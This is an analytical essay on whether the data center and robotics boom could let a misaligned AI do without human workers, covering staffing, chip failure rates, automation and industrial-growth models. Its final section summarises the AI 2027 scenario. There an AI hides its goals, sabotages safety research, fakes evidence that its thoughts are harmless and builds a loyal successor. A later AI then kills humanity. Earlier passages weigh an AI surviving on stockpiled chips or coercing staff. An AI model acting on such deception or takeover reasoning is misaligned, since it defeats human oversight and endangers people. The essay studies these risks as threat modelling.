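If Cotra and Binder are right that control is the main obstacle, a software update with a better model could turn some robots bought for research into workers, without any new factory. It would do less for the most popular robots, such as the child-sized ones that dance at shopping malls, which would still be too small to lift a heavy server into a rack.

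## Does the boom make AI less dependent on people, or more?

The strongest objection to step 2 of the buildout argument is that the boom is adding server racks much faster than robots that can install servers in them. Companies are putting most of their money into computers, and until robots can do the work, people have to install, power, repair and eventually replace each one. If more computers mean more work that only people can do, the boom has so far made AI more dependent on people, and Lee's intervention window may be getting longer.

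The table shows how far the boom has built each of the six layers that a self-sufficient AI would need. "Being built" means companies are paying for a layer at a scale sufficient for an AI. "Partly built" means they are adding equipment that many people still have to run or supply, and "hardly touched" means little exists beyond trials.

| Layer | State in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
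| Running computers | Being built | Install and connect the hardware |
| Electricity and cooling | Partly built | Supply fuel, maintain generators and pumps, run the grid |
| Repair | Hardly touched, except for faults that software can clear | Nearly all work inside the racks |
| General physical work | Hardly touched; makers ship robots, but few do useful work | Almost everything |
| Chip fabrication | Partly built | Tune and fix the machines |
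| Mining and materials | Hardly touched | Dig, refine and ship |

The objection applies to most of the table. But data centers need people for some work only until they open, and for other work as long as they run.

### Who builds a data center and who runs it

The trade publication Construction Owners reported that about 6,000 people were working at the Stargate site in Abilene as it neared completion, and put the number of permanent jobs there at about 300. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported an early guarantee of only 57 jobs, though the developer, Crusoe, expected more than 100, including technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. DatacenterDynamics found at least 35 openings for technicians and several more for night technicians on Oracle's job site. Applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles.

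If each of the eight buildings at Abilene holds 50,000 chips, the site has 400,000 chips, or about 1,300 for each permanent job. By the earlier rough estimate, those chips could run 20 million copies of an AI worker, or about 67,000 for each job.

Construction takes far more labor. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data center capacity takes about 5 person-years of work and each megawatt of new generation about 6. A 1 GW site with a 1 GW power plant would therefore take around 11,000 person-years. If AI investment continues through 2030 on the scale of the Second Industrial Revolution, CSIS expects the United States to need about 140,000 more skilled tradespeople than it would otherwise have. Even if the boom ends like the dot-com bubble, CSIS expects the country to need 63,000 more. OpenAI (2025) said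 its own plans for the next five years would take an estimated 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialized electrical work.

Companies already have trouble finding these people. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's American data center expansion. Some of Microsoft's electricians commute as far as 75 miles. Bloomberg reported that labor shortages had helped delay some of Oracle's sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, but Oracle denied this. In Abilene, the electrical contractor Scotty Wristen told The Texas Tribune that he had lost five workers to the data centers, which offered $35 an hour plus overtime when he could pay $20. A local builder said his houses now took two months longer to finish.

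These shortages could slow the boom, but they give people little power over an AI in a finished data center. The electricians move on to the next site, and the AI needs them again only to expand. It still needs the permanent staff, who are also scarce. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 percent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The share of operators who lacked electrical skills rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 38 percent. The survey covers data centers of all kinds, so it may understate the problem at AI sites, which need rarer skills.

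### Fuel, water and parts

The permanent staff can keep a site running only while other people keep supplying it. A gas plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn about 66 cubic meters of gas every second to produce 1 GW, or 5.7 million cubic meters a day. A site can't store enough gas to run for long at that rate, so a data center with its own turbines stops soon after its pipeline supply is cut off. Donnellan and colleagues list fuel deliveries among the factors that may cause more power failures as operators generate more of their own electricity.

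Private generators can also break down. In a separate Uptime Institute survey, 39 percent of power-related outages involved the backup power units that bridge short interruptions, and 28 percent involved generators.

Companies have found it easier to reduce their dependence on water. A site that removed 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporating water would use about 36,000 metric tons a day. Many new AI data centers instead pump the same water around a closed loop and cool it with fans or chillers, which use more electricity than evaporation. These sites still need pumps, filters, coolant and people to fix leaks.

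Spare parts are harder to do without because they come from many suppliers. In the 2026 survey, the share of operators whose managers were "very concerned" about supply disruptions rose by eight percentage points. An AI could stock up on parts, as operators do, but it would still need a person or robot to fetch and install them.

### How long a stock of chips would last

The most important spare part is the AI chip. Estimates of its life differ partly because they measure different things. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators replace servers of all kinds after about 41 months, often because newer ones do more work. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous set of research notes, says the big cloud companies spread the cost of GPUs over five to six years in their accounts. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported a guess by an unnamed Google architect that GPUs in data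 centers last only one to three years. An AI trying to survive could keep using old chips that no business would want, so only the time until they physically fail would matter.

Meta's records from training its Llama 3.1 model give one estimate. Lockwood lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. As a yearly rate, this is

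(148 + 72) ÷ 16,000 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent, the figure that Shilov gives. It probably overstates permanent losses, because some faulty GPUs work again after a reset. The anonymous notes estimate that about 4 percent fail for good each year. They point to the Delta system in Illinois, where 8 of 608 newer GPUs developed memory faults of a permanent kind in 146 days, or 3.3 percent a year from that cause alone. Such notes are weak evidence, but the calculation is easy to check.

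Suppose Abilene's 400,000 chips keep their power and cooling but nobody delivers a new chip. If the same share fails every year,

chips left = chips at the start × (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

The last row uses *GATE*'s yearly loss of 30 percent.

| Yearly failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 384,000 | 326,000 | 266,000 | 17 years |
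| 9 percent | 364,000 | 250,000 | 156,000 | 7 years |
| 30 percent | 280,000 | 67,000 | 11,000 | 2 years |

The first two rows are probably too optimistic for an unattended site. Chips may fail more often as they age, and a working chip is useless once its server fails. At the failure rates *ReviveMoE* cites, half the servers could fail within three years. The network would probably last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba figures in which about 0.06 percent of server-to-switch links failed each month, and 0.05 percent of switches had critical errors or crashed.

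Operators also buy spare capacity so that failures do not interrupt their customers' work. Cui and colleagues calculated that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than their work requires. If all of the extra 20 percent worked, it would cover almost two years of losses at 9 percent a year.

The boom makes AI more dependent on chip factories to run at full scale, but it also adds to the stock of chips an AI could survive on without them. At a 9 percent failure rate, the owner of Abilene would need 36,000 new chips a year to keep the site full, and a site twice as large would need twice as many. An AI that needed only to survive could let the stock shrink. Each doubling of the starting stock would give it another seven years before it was down to any given number of chips.

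### Chip factories and what their workers know

An AI would need to make chips to last indefinitely or to grow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML's engineers help customers keep these machines running.

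A government that wanted to stop the supply of new AI chips would therefore need to act in only a few places, and cloud companies could not replace them by building more data centers. Cotra told Lee that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity, and that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two. TSMC is building new factories and now makes chips for Nvidia in Arizona as well as Taiwan, but the new factories need people who know how to run them.

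Lee doubts that an AI could easily learn what those people know. In a debate, he and Cotra discussed what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a certain fault, and much of this knowledge, which economists call tacit knowledge, has never been written down. Lee thinks there are similar gaps in what has been written down throughout the economy.

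Cotra's first answer was that AI companies would already have trained their systems on this work, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Her second was that AI might become good enough at learning in general not to need that training. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects AI to get much better in both ways within ten years.

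Her first answer requires the factories' owners to cooperate. Someone has to record what the workers do and let an AI try it, which takes time, and the owners can refuse. Chip makers guard their methods closely, so they might also keep the trained system to themselves. A misaligned AI running in another company's data center would then have to steal that system or persuade it to help. If the chip maker's own AI were misaligned, it would already have the knowledge.

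Under the second answer, the AI would not need anyone's permission, but experiments in a chip factory are slow. An advanced chip takes roughly three months and hundreds of steps to make, so an AI that waited for finished chips could run only about twenty experiments one after another in five years. It could learn faster by running many at once and measuring the wafers after each step, as factories do now. An experiment could also ruin a machine that the AI couldn't replace.

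An AI could survive Lee's "decades," though. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, about 60,000 of Abilene's 400,000 would still work after twenty years, but at 30 percent a year only about 300 would. Whether an AI could last long enough to relearn chip making by trial depends heavily on the failure rate, which nobody has measured over such a long period, and on whether it could keep the power on.

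### How far companies have automated the work

People who make the buildout argument reply to this objection that a company that depends on scarce workers has a reason to automate their work, so this dependence may create demand for robots. Cotra, who expects a race to automate, adds that AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain themselves.

Some companies have started to automate data center work. Meta has been testing two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED. It is also testing a robot arm that restarts servers and, at its Prometheus site in Ohio, machines that remove and reinsert components, a common first repair. One worker thought a successful cable robot could remove up to 80 percent of the work in some jobs. But the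 Altoona robots are slower than people and work under supervision, and Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and can't tell a red warning light from a green one.

Microsoft has gone further in demonstrations aimed at "self-maintaining datacenters". Its project page, *CRAFT*, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a GB200 switch. In another experiment, one arm used a chopstick-like tool to part tangled cables while a second arm plugged in a component. Cables are hard for robots to work with because they bend, overlap and hide the socket. A robot that can handle them could do much of the routine work on a network, though it would still need someone to bring it the right part and repair its arms.

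Other machines do narrower jobs. DatacenterDynamics reported that Google has tested robots that handle hard drives and other equipment. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) describes Amazon machines that process used hardware, extending its life by one to two years. It also describes a drilling robot from the toolmaker DeWalt that a hyperscaler used in ten phases of data center construction, where it drilled ten times as fast as people. Robot dogs that cost about $300,000 each now patrol some large sites (Angelo, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece are now guarding*, 2026), but patrolling is much simpler than repair. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that she had seen many pilots and "no provable working solution".

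Operators are also cautious about giving AI control of the equipment, which step 3 of the buildout argument requires. In the 2026 survey, 71 percent said they would trust a properly trained AI to analyze sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16 percent would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment, up from 14 percent a year earlier. According to the survey report, opinions are likely to change as operators get to know specialist tools.

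Chip factories automated much of their routine work long before the boom. Overhead carriers move wafers between machines, and people seldom touch the wafers. Lee suspects that the remaining workers are mostly there to fix machines at any hour. That is partly why he doubted that replacing them would speed the factories up much. Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that the shortage of trained workers comes up whenever the United States tries to bring chip making home. She thought automation would help by letting companies open more factories.

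A few factories in other industries go further and run "dark", with the lights off because nobody works on the floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc was already doing this in the early 2000s, using robots that built other robots and could run unattended for as long as 30 days. People still maintained the machines and supplied what they used. More than twenty years later, most factories are still not dark, which supports Lee's view that the last few percent of the work is the hardest to automate.

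### Which gaps the money is closing

Companies that are short of workers can train or recruit more people instead of automating. Google has pledged $15 million to train electrical workers, Texas has made it easier for electricians from three other states to transfer their licenses, and Meta is paying for programs meant to train thousands of tradespeople a year while it tests robots. NABTU, the federation of North American building unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI and described it as a recognition that "none of this work happens without" skilled construction workers. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so much of this training won't produce qualified workers until around 2030. If useful robots arrive first, companies may buy them instead.

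The incentive to automate also varies from job to job. If a 1 GW data center cost $30 billion and, for simplicity, we assume it loses all its value over five years, it loses about $16 million a day. If its 300 permanent workers cost $100,000 each, replacing them all would save $30 million a year, less than the site loses in two idle days. An owner would be foolish to replace good technicians with robots that caused even slightly more downtime. But a robot that got the site open a month sooner would be worth about $500 million. CSIS similarly says that labor is a small part of a data center's cost but that delay is enormously expensive.

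This suggests that companies will automate first where people are slowing construction or faults take too long to fix, as the drilling robot and the cable trials do. They have much less reason to replace the last few hundred people at a site that works well. If an AI needed only those few hundred, it might try to bribe or coerce them, as Cotra fears. For now, it also needs the people throughout the supply chain that supports them.

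The commercial reply is weakest for these distant suppliers. Collier asked Cotra who would bother to train an AI for each of the thousands of components behind a chip, when automating many of them offers little reward. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do it, much as one language model learned to write code, essays and conversation. The same robot could work in the quartz mine or the pump-seal factory, so nobody would have to make a separate business case for automating each. Until such robots exist, the boom gives those suppliers more orders, which they fill mostly by hiring people.

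## How fast could industry come to run without human labor?

Cotra's answer depends on robots that can do almost any physical job. If someone builds them, companies might automate repair, mining and other layers that the boom has hardly touched, for the same reasons they now pay for data centers. Two sets of models estimate how fast that could happen. Both assume AGI and consider what factory owners would want to build once they could manufacture their workers. Neither includes an AI with goals of its own, hostile or otherwise. Forethought mentions takeover only as one reason the speed matters, because many routes to it involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

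### Directed workers, then robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* for Forethought and call it a rough research note. They expect industry to speed up later than AI research, and by a smaller amount, because a new AI model can run as millions of copies at once, while new robots have to be built in factories. They divide the industrial speed-up into three stages.

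In the first stage people still do the physical work. AI directs each of them, as in the milestone that Cotra put to Lee, and also reorganizes whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Forethought thinks closing these gaps could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years" if people whose office jobs have gone to AI also take up manual work.

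That looks too fast. Ten times as many goods would take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, however well people worked. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* suggests that electricity output would need five to eight years to grow even eightfold with robots doing all the work. Binder is also less hopeful about management. *Part 3* estimates that a very good factory is only about 50 percent more productive than an average one and assumes that AI could close a third of that gap. It measures productivity as output per unit of all inputs, including machines, which may explain some of the disagreement.

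In the second stage robots replace the workers. No single robot copies itself. Instead, a whole set of factories makes the parts and machines for more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they held. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, doubling their stock would have taken

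5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that very capable AI managers could cut this two-year estimate by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. The data support the two-year estimate, but the further reduction is a judgment about AI. The note's main text gives the answer as "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years". Both would be quick by past standards, since the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

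The third stage consists of much smaller machines, down to the scale of atoms, because small things can copy themselves faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons with animals weak evidence and says that almost nobody works out how hard particular future technologies would be to build. The only public exception it names is Binder's work on energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a solar power system designed to last one year instead of twenty-five and finds that energy production could double within weeks. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Part 4 says that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does.

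### Binder's input-output model

Binder's main estimate assumes no new technology beyond AGI and the robots it controls. It starts from an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminum smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast the United States' steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The newest detailed American table covers 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables show the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

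The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it used everything it made to make more of itself. For a single industry the calculation is short:

growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) ÷ equipment needed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $60 of equipment makes $100 of goods a year. Production uses up $50 of the goods, and another $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $40 can become new equipment, so the industry can grow at a rate of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67 a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) ÷ 0.67 years, or just over one year. If its owners consume half of the $40, doubling takes twice as long.

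Real industries need one another's products, so the calculation has to balance all of them at once:

x − Ax − Dx = gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, table A gives the inputs an industry uses up, D gives the equipment it must replace, and B gives the equipment it must have. Von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that can all grow together at the highest rate, g. That mix has much more machinery, metal and construction than today's American economy, and hardly any consumer goods.

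Binder adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace workers and finds that such an economy could double roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates a doubling time of about 15 months at the hours American factories kept in 2017, and 10 to 11 months if they ran as hard as they could in an emergency. Allowing for a six-month delay before structures come into use, a one-month delay for equipment, and more expensive mining raises the emergency figure to about 14 months. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

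Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing what wears out. They have little reason to build many more factories, because nobody would be free to work in them. This labor shortage no longer limits construction once factories can also produce the workers.

Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would make no significant difference. At 2017 hours, however, Part 1's pessimistic case takes just over two years to double, against 15 months in the central case. Part 1 bases an artificial worker's computing needs on an estimate of what would match a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. In the comments, its author accepts that a thousandfold increase in those needs could be a strong drag until costs fell.

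Growth could also be faster than the main estimate. Part 3 reaches a doubling time of four to eight months by assuming that industry is reorganized to suit robots. Robots need no offices, and cheap labor makes some old methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Part 3 describes a limit more than a forecast, however, because it also assumes that buildings go up as fast as the fastest on record and that regulation causes no delay.

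### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder's simplest argument about motives is a sum any factory owner could do. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour:

$30,000 ÷ $30 an hour = 1,000 hours ≈ 42 days

If the robot works around the clock, it earns back its purchase price in six weeks. After that, the owner's only expenses are electricity, repairs and the computing that controls it, so the profit alone would be almost enough reason to buy one.

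Both the price and the hours are optimistic for now. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of today's humanoids at about $100,000 and assumes that it falls by 20 percent each time production doubles. Reaching $30,000 would take between five and six doublings, or about 42 times as much production. Only small models, such as Unitree's, already cost less. By the earlier estimate, a slow robot that needs charging and repairs might do only about 45 hours' worth of human work a week.

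| Price of the robot | Matches a person and never stops | Does 45 hours' worth of work a week |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 22 weeks |
| $100,000 | 20 weeks | 74 weeks |

A robot's durability matters more than its price in this calculation. A robot that took 74 weeks to earn back its price would still be a good investment if it lasted five years. One that wears out after a month does at most about $22,000 worth of work, which is less than even the lower price.

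A six-week payback also doesn't mean that robots could double their numbers in six weeks, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Davidson and Hadshar account for this in a similar calculation, which they use as a second check on their doubling time. They suppose that a $100,000 robot, working day and night under the control of an expert AI, does six times the work of an American laborer earning $40,000 a year. It then produces $240,000 of value a year and pays for itself in five months. But the robot's maker spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the factories have to double too, and their cost has to be paid ten times as fast. Building in a hurry also costs more. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineers might bring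 it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the factory figures.

### The first four years

A yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machine shops and robot factories. Part 2 is about how long the United States would take to build such an economy, assuming AI and robots could do every job from the first day and people kept consuming as much as they do now.

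Electricity is the best guide to how fast industry could grow, since everything needs it and it expands more slowly than any other essential industry. Its output doubles after about four years and doubles again about two years later. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity takes longer because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. If people saved only 30 percent of their income and every project took a year to come into use, electricity would take nearly seven years to double.

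In these early years goods would cost more, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Binder thinks more people would plausibly work in factories while the boom lasted. The start of an industrial explosion might therefore look much like the data center boom, with high prices and a shortage of electricians. It would be hard to tell from the job market alone that industry would soon stop depending on human labor.

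The present boom could shorten the transition to industry that runs without human labor. Part 2 starts from the economy as it is and notes that if industry shifts toward automation and equipment before AGI arrives, it will have less left to change afterward. The power plants that companies are building now for data centers would also add to the electricity supply, which takes the longest to grow.

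### Work that people would still have to do

All these estimates assume that robots can do everything production requires. Binder expects this because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and Binder thinks an AI that had mastered all of them could control a machine. This conclusion follows almost directly from such a demanding definition of AGI. A system that fell short of that definition could automate most office work and might still be unable to operate the robots that production requires. Binder says current systems are not close to AGI.

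If instead one task in twenty resists automation, Binder replies, the people freed from the other nineteen could all do that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Binder argues that AI would probably have learned the remaining task by then. The arithmetic is right if people can move freely between jobs, but an accountant can't quickly become a lineman, and the remaining work may be as widely scattered as Lee expects.

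The reply has a more serious gap when applied to an AI trying to do without people. In Binder's example, industry grows twentyfold while every worker does something that no machine can do, so production would stop if they all stopped working. Industry could therefore grow rapidly while still depending completely on people, and it would not even have reached the threshold that Cotra calls adequacy.

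*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks "weak links": the scarcest one limits total output, however much machines produce elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data going back to 1950 and ran it forward. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy change as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks.

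Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their model also infers the speed of future automation from the past, an inference that people who expect AGI soon dispute. Although their dates differ from Binder's, they too expect explosive growth once no essential task requires people. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. Part 1 acknowledges that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that this may be right. The main open question is how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

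### Reliability and parts

Companies can order robots in large numbers only if the robots work reliably. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists sustained uptime as one of the main hurdles, along with cost, dexterity and safety around people. It also describes the suppliers of many critical parts as not ready for large-scale production.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), identifies which parts would run short. It assumes that ordinary human engineers and workers run the factories, so it applies to the start of the process, before robots can help much. The tightest limit is on reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40, and the world's entire output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous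 hands might need three times as many reducers. Suppliers can expand because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, but building a new robot factory takes at best six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

Denain and Rivière think that if a leap in ability set off a rush for robots at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If makers built 5 million in 2030 and doubled their output every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2034, the low end of what Lee thinks would be needed to replace human workers. Under Binder's assumptions, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, near the top of the range implied by Denain and Rivière's figures.

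Chips are a harder problem for Binder's method. A commenter on Part 1 argued that chip making might be the bottleneck because it is very complex and slow to expand. The author replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could spend much more on them, but admitted to not having looked into this in detail. An input-output table averages everything within an industry, so it can hide a single critical machine. Part 1 also leaves out trade, so it in effect assumes that domestic factories could supply the lithography machines that only ASML makes, at the usual cost of machinery.

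### Rules, materials and customers

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots but thinks that stopping it would be very hard. A state that banned robots would lose factories and profits to its neighbors, and a country that gave them up would fall behind its rivals. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much, including weapons. This is the strongest form of step 2 of the buildout argument, because it gives even owners and governments who would prefer to wait a reason to build.

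A simplified model in Part 2 shows why partial bans might achieve little. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of American GDP into factories that reproduce themselves, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent. At today's GDP, 0.1 percent is about $32 billion a year, less than Microsoft spent on capex in the third quarter of 2026. But a small group investing that much would still have to buy its first machines and chips, and governments could forbid the sale. According to a summary of Binder's interview with Forethought, yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That can be true only of rules that raise costs or add delays, because a rule requiring a person in every power plant would again leave one task in twenty that machines may not do.

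Critics also ask where the materials would come from. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* mocks the idea of robots that build factories from resources mined by robots from those same factories. An input-output model accounts for this circularity because it includes the mining machines along with everything else. The objection is stronger at the start, before the mining robots exist.

Metal supplies would last a long time. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so higher mining costs would do little to slow overall growth. Copper is among the metals most affected. Part 1 estimates that by the time the economy had grown tenfold, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15 percent copper, down from 0.5 percent now, and would need over three times as much equipment per ton. Aluminum could replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, since growing the economy fourfold would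 use up most of the reserves. At today's costs, switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years than one.

One objection is that there wouldn't be enough demand for all these goods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the industrial equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore absorb more than three doublings of output, provided that those who want the goods can pay for them.

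Some of the demand might not come from consumers. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker describes much of a machine-only economy as "a closed loop", in which machines buy from machines. Governments in an arms race would also keep buying. But the demand objection concerns how large industry would become, and an AI that wanted to survive without people would mainly need industry to be automated. A modest number of mines and factories that ran themselves would serve it better than an economy twenty times larger that still depended on human workers.

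### If AGI comes late or robots stay poor

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Binder's work, thinks it shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is (Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). That seems fair, because the models measure time from when AI can do all the work and provide no evidence about when that will be. Binder considers both 2030 and 2050 possible, and calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty.

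If AGI comes in 2050, most of the chips companies are buying now will have failed or been scrapped long before then. Some of the buildings, power plants and transmission lines would still be useful. The boom would then have supplied an early part of the physical base, but people would have had two more decades to decide how much of the rest to automate.

If AI becomes very capable while robots stay clumsy or fragile, industry could stop at Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI plans the work and a growing number of people carry it out. Owners would have good reason to want this, since it would raise output without waiting for better robots. AI would gain a great deal of control over production, as step 3 requires, but it would need people as much as before, and they could still refuse to work.

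Economic data could help show whether industry is moving toward running without human labor. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* traces each dollar spent on a product back through the whole supply chain to determine how much of it pays for machines and other capital instead of labor. If that share approached 100 percent for chips, power equipment and robots, the industries an AI needs most would be close to running without human workers.

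## Why would a misaligned AI not have to show its intent?

Such figures would show how far automation had gone, but not whether an AI was waiting for it. Step 4 of the buildout argument is that a misaligned AI could behave well the whole time, because people would build what it needed for their own reasons. Shulman sketched this in his interview with Patel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025, gives the most detailed version. In the "race" ending, one of two, people build a robot economy for the AI, and it then kills nearly everyone.

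The story is a scenario, and its authors don't expect events to follow it closely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but he thinks working through a specific case is useful even if that case is improbable.

### The race ending of AI 2027

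In a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI in September 2027, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human and does not share its makers' goals. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data center, because as long as it seems loyal, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an escape is possible but not the most likely course, because people would eventually notice and the AI would lose more than it gained. They also list reasons they could be wrong. The AI might find it hard to pass its goals on to a successor. A company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty fixes that didn't work, so the AI might lose little by getting caught. Copies outside the data center could also act without human approval.

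OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the evidence isn't conclusive. An older model finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. A whistleblower leaks the findings to The New York Times. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4 itself.

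In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 is advising senior officials by December 2027. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps making itself useful.

The factories come afterward, in 2028, when Agent-5 convinces American military leaders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules and AI plans production. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in them. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

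In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everyone, but the old AIs have designed it to serve their own interests. Consensus-1 waits longer than people would expect a treacherous AI to wait, and they trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030, when people are only an obstacle to its expansion, it releases biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

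The table shows which of these events depend on an AI deceiving or persuading anyone.

| When | Event | What makes it happen |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2027 | Agent-4 hides its goals and makes Agent-5 loyal to itself | Deceit |
| October 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 running | Mainly rivalry with China |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5 gains more authority | Real usefulness, plus faked evidence that its thoughts are harmless |
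| 2028 | Both countries hurry to arm | Rivalry, plus persuasion by the AIs |
| 2028 | Investors, governments and workers build the zones | Profit and rivalry |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month | Profit and rivalry |
| 2029 | A treaty replaces both AIs with Consensus-1 | Deceit |
| Late 2029 | More zones open around the world | Profit: early investors are now trillionaires |
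| Early 2030 | Robots expand into areas where people live | Profit, plus the AI's hold over governments and media |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 attacks | Secrecy |

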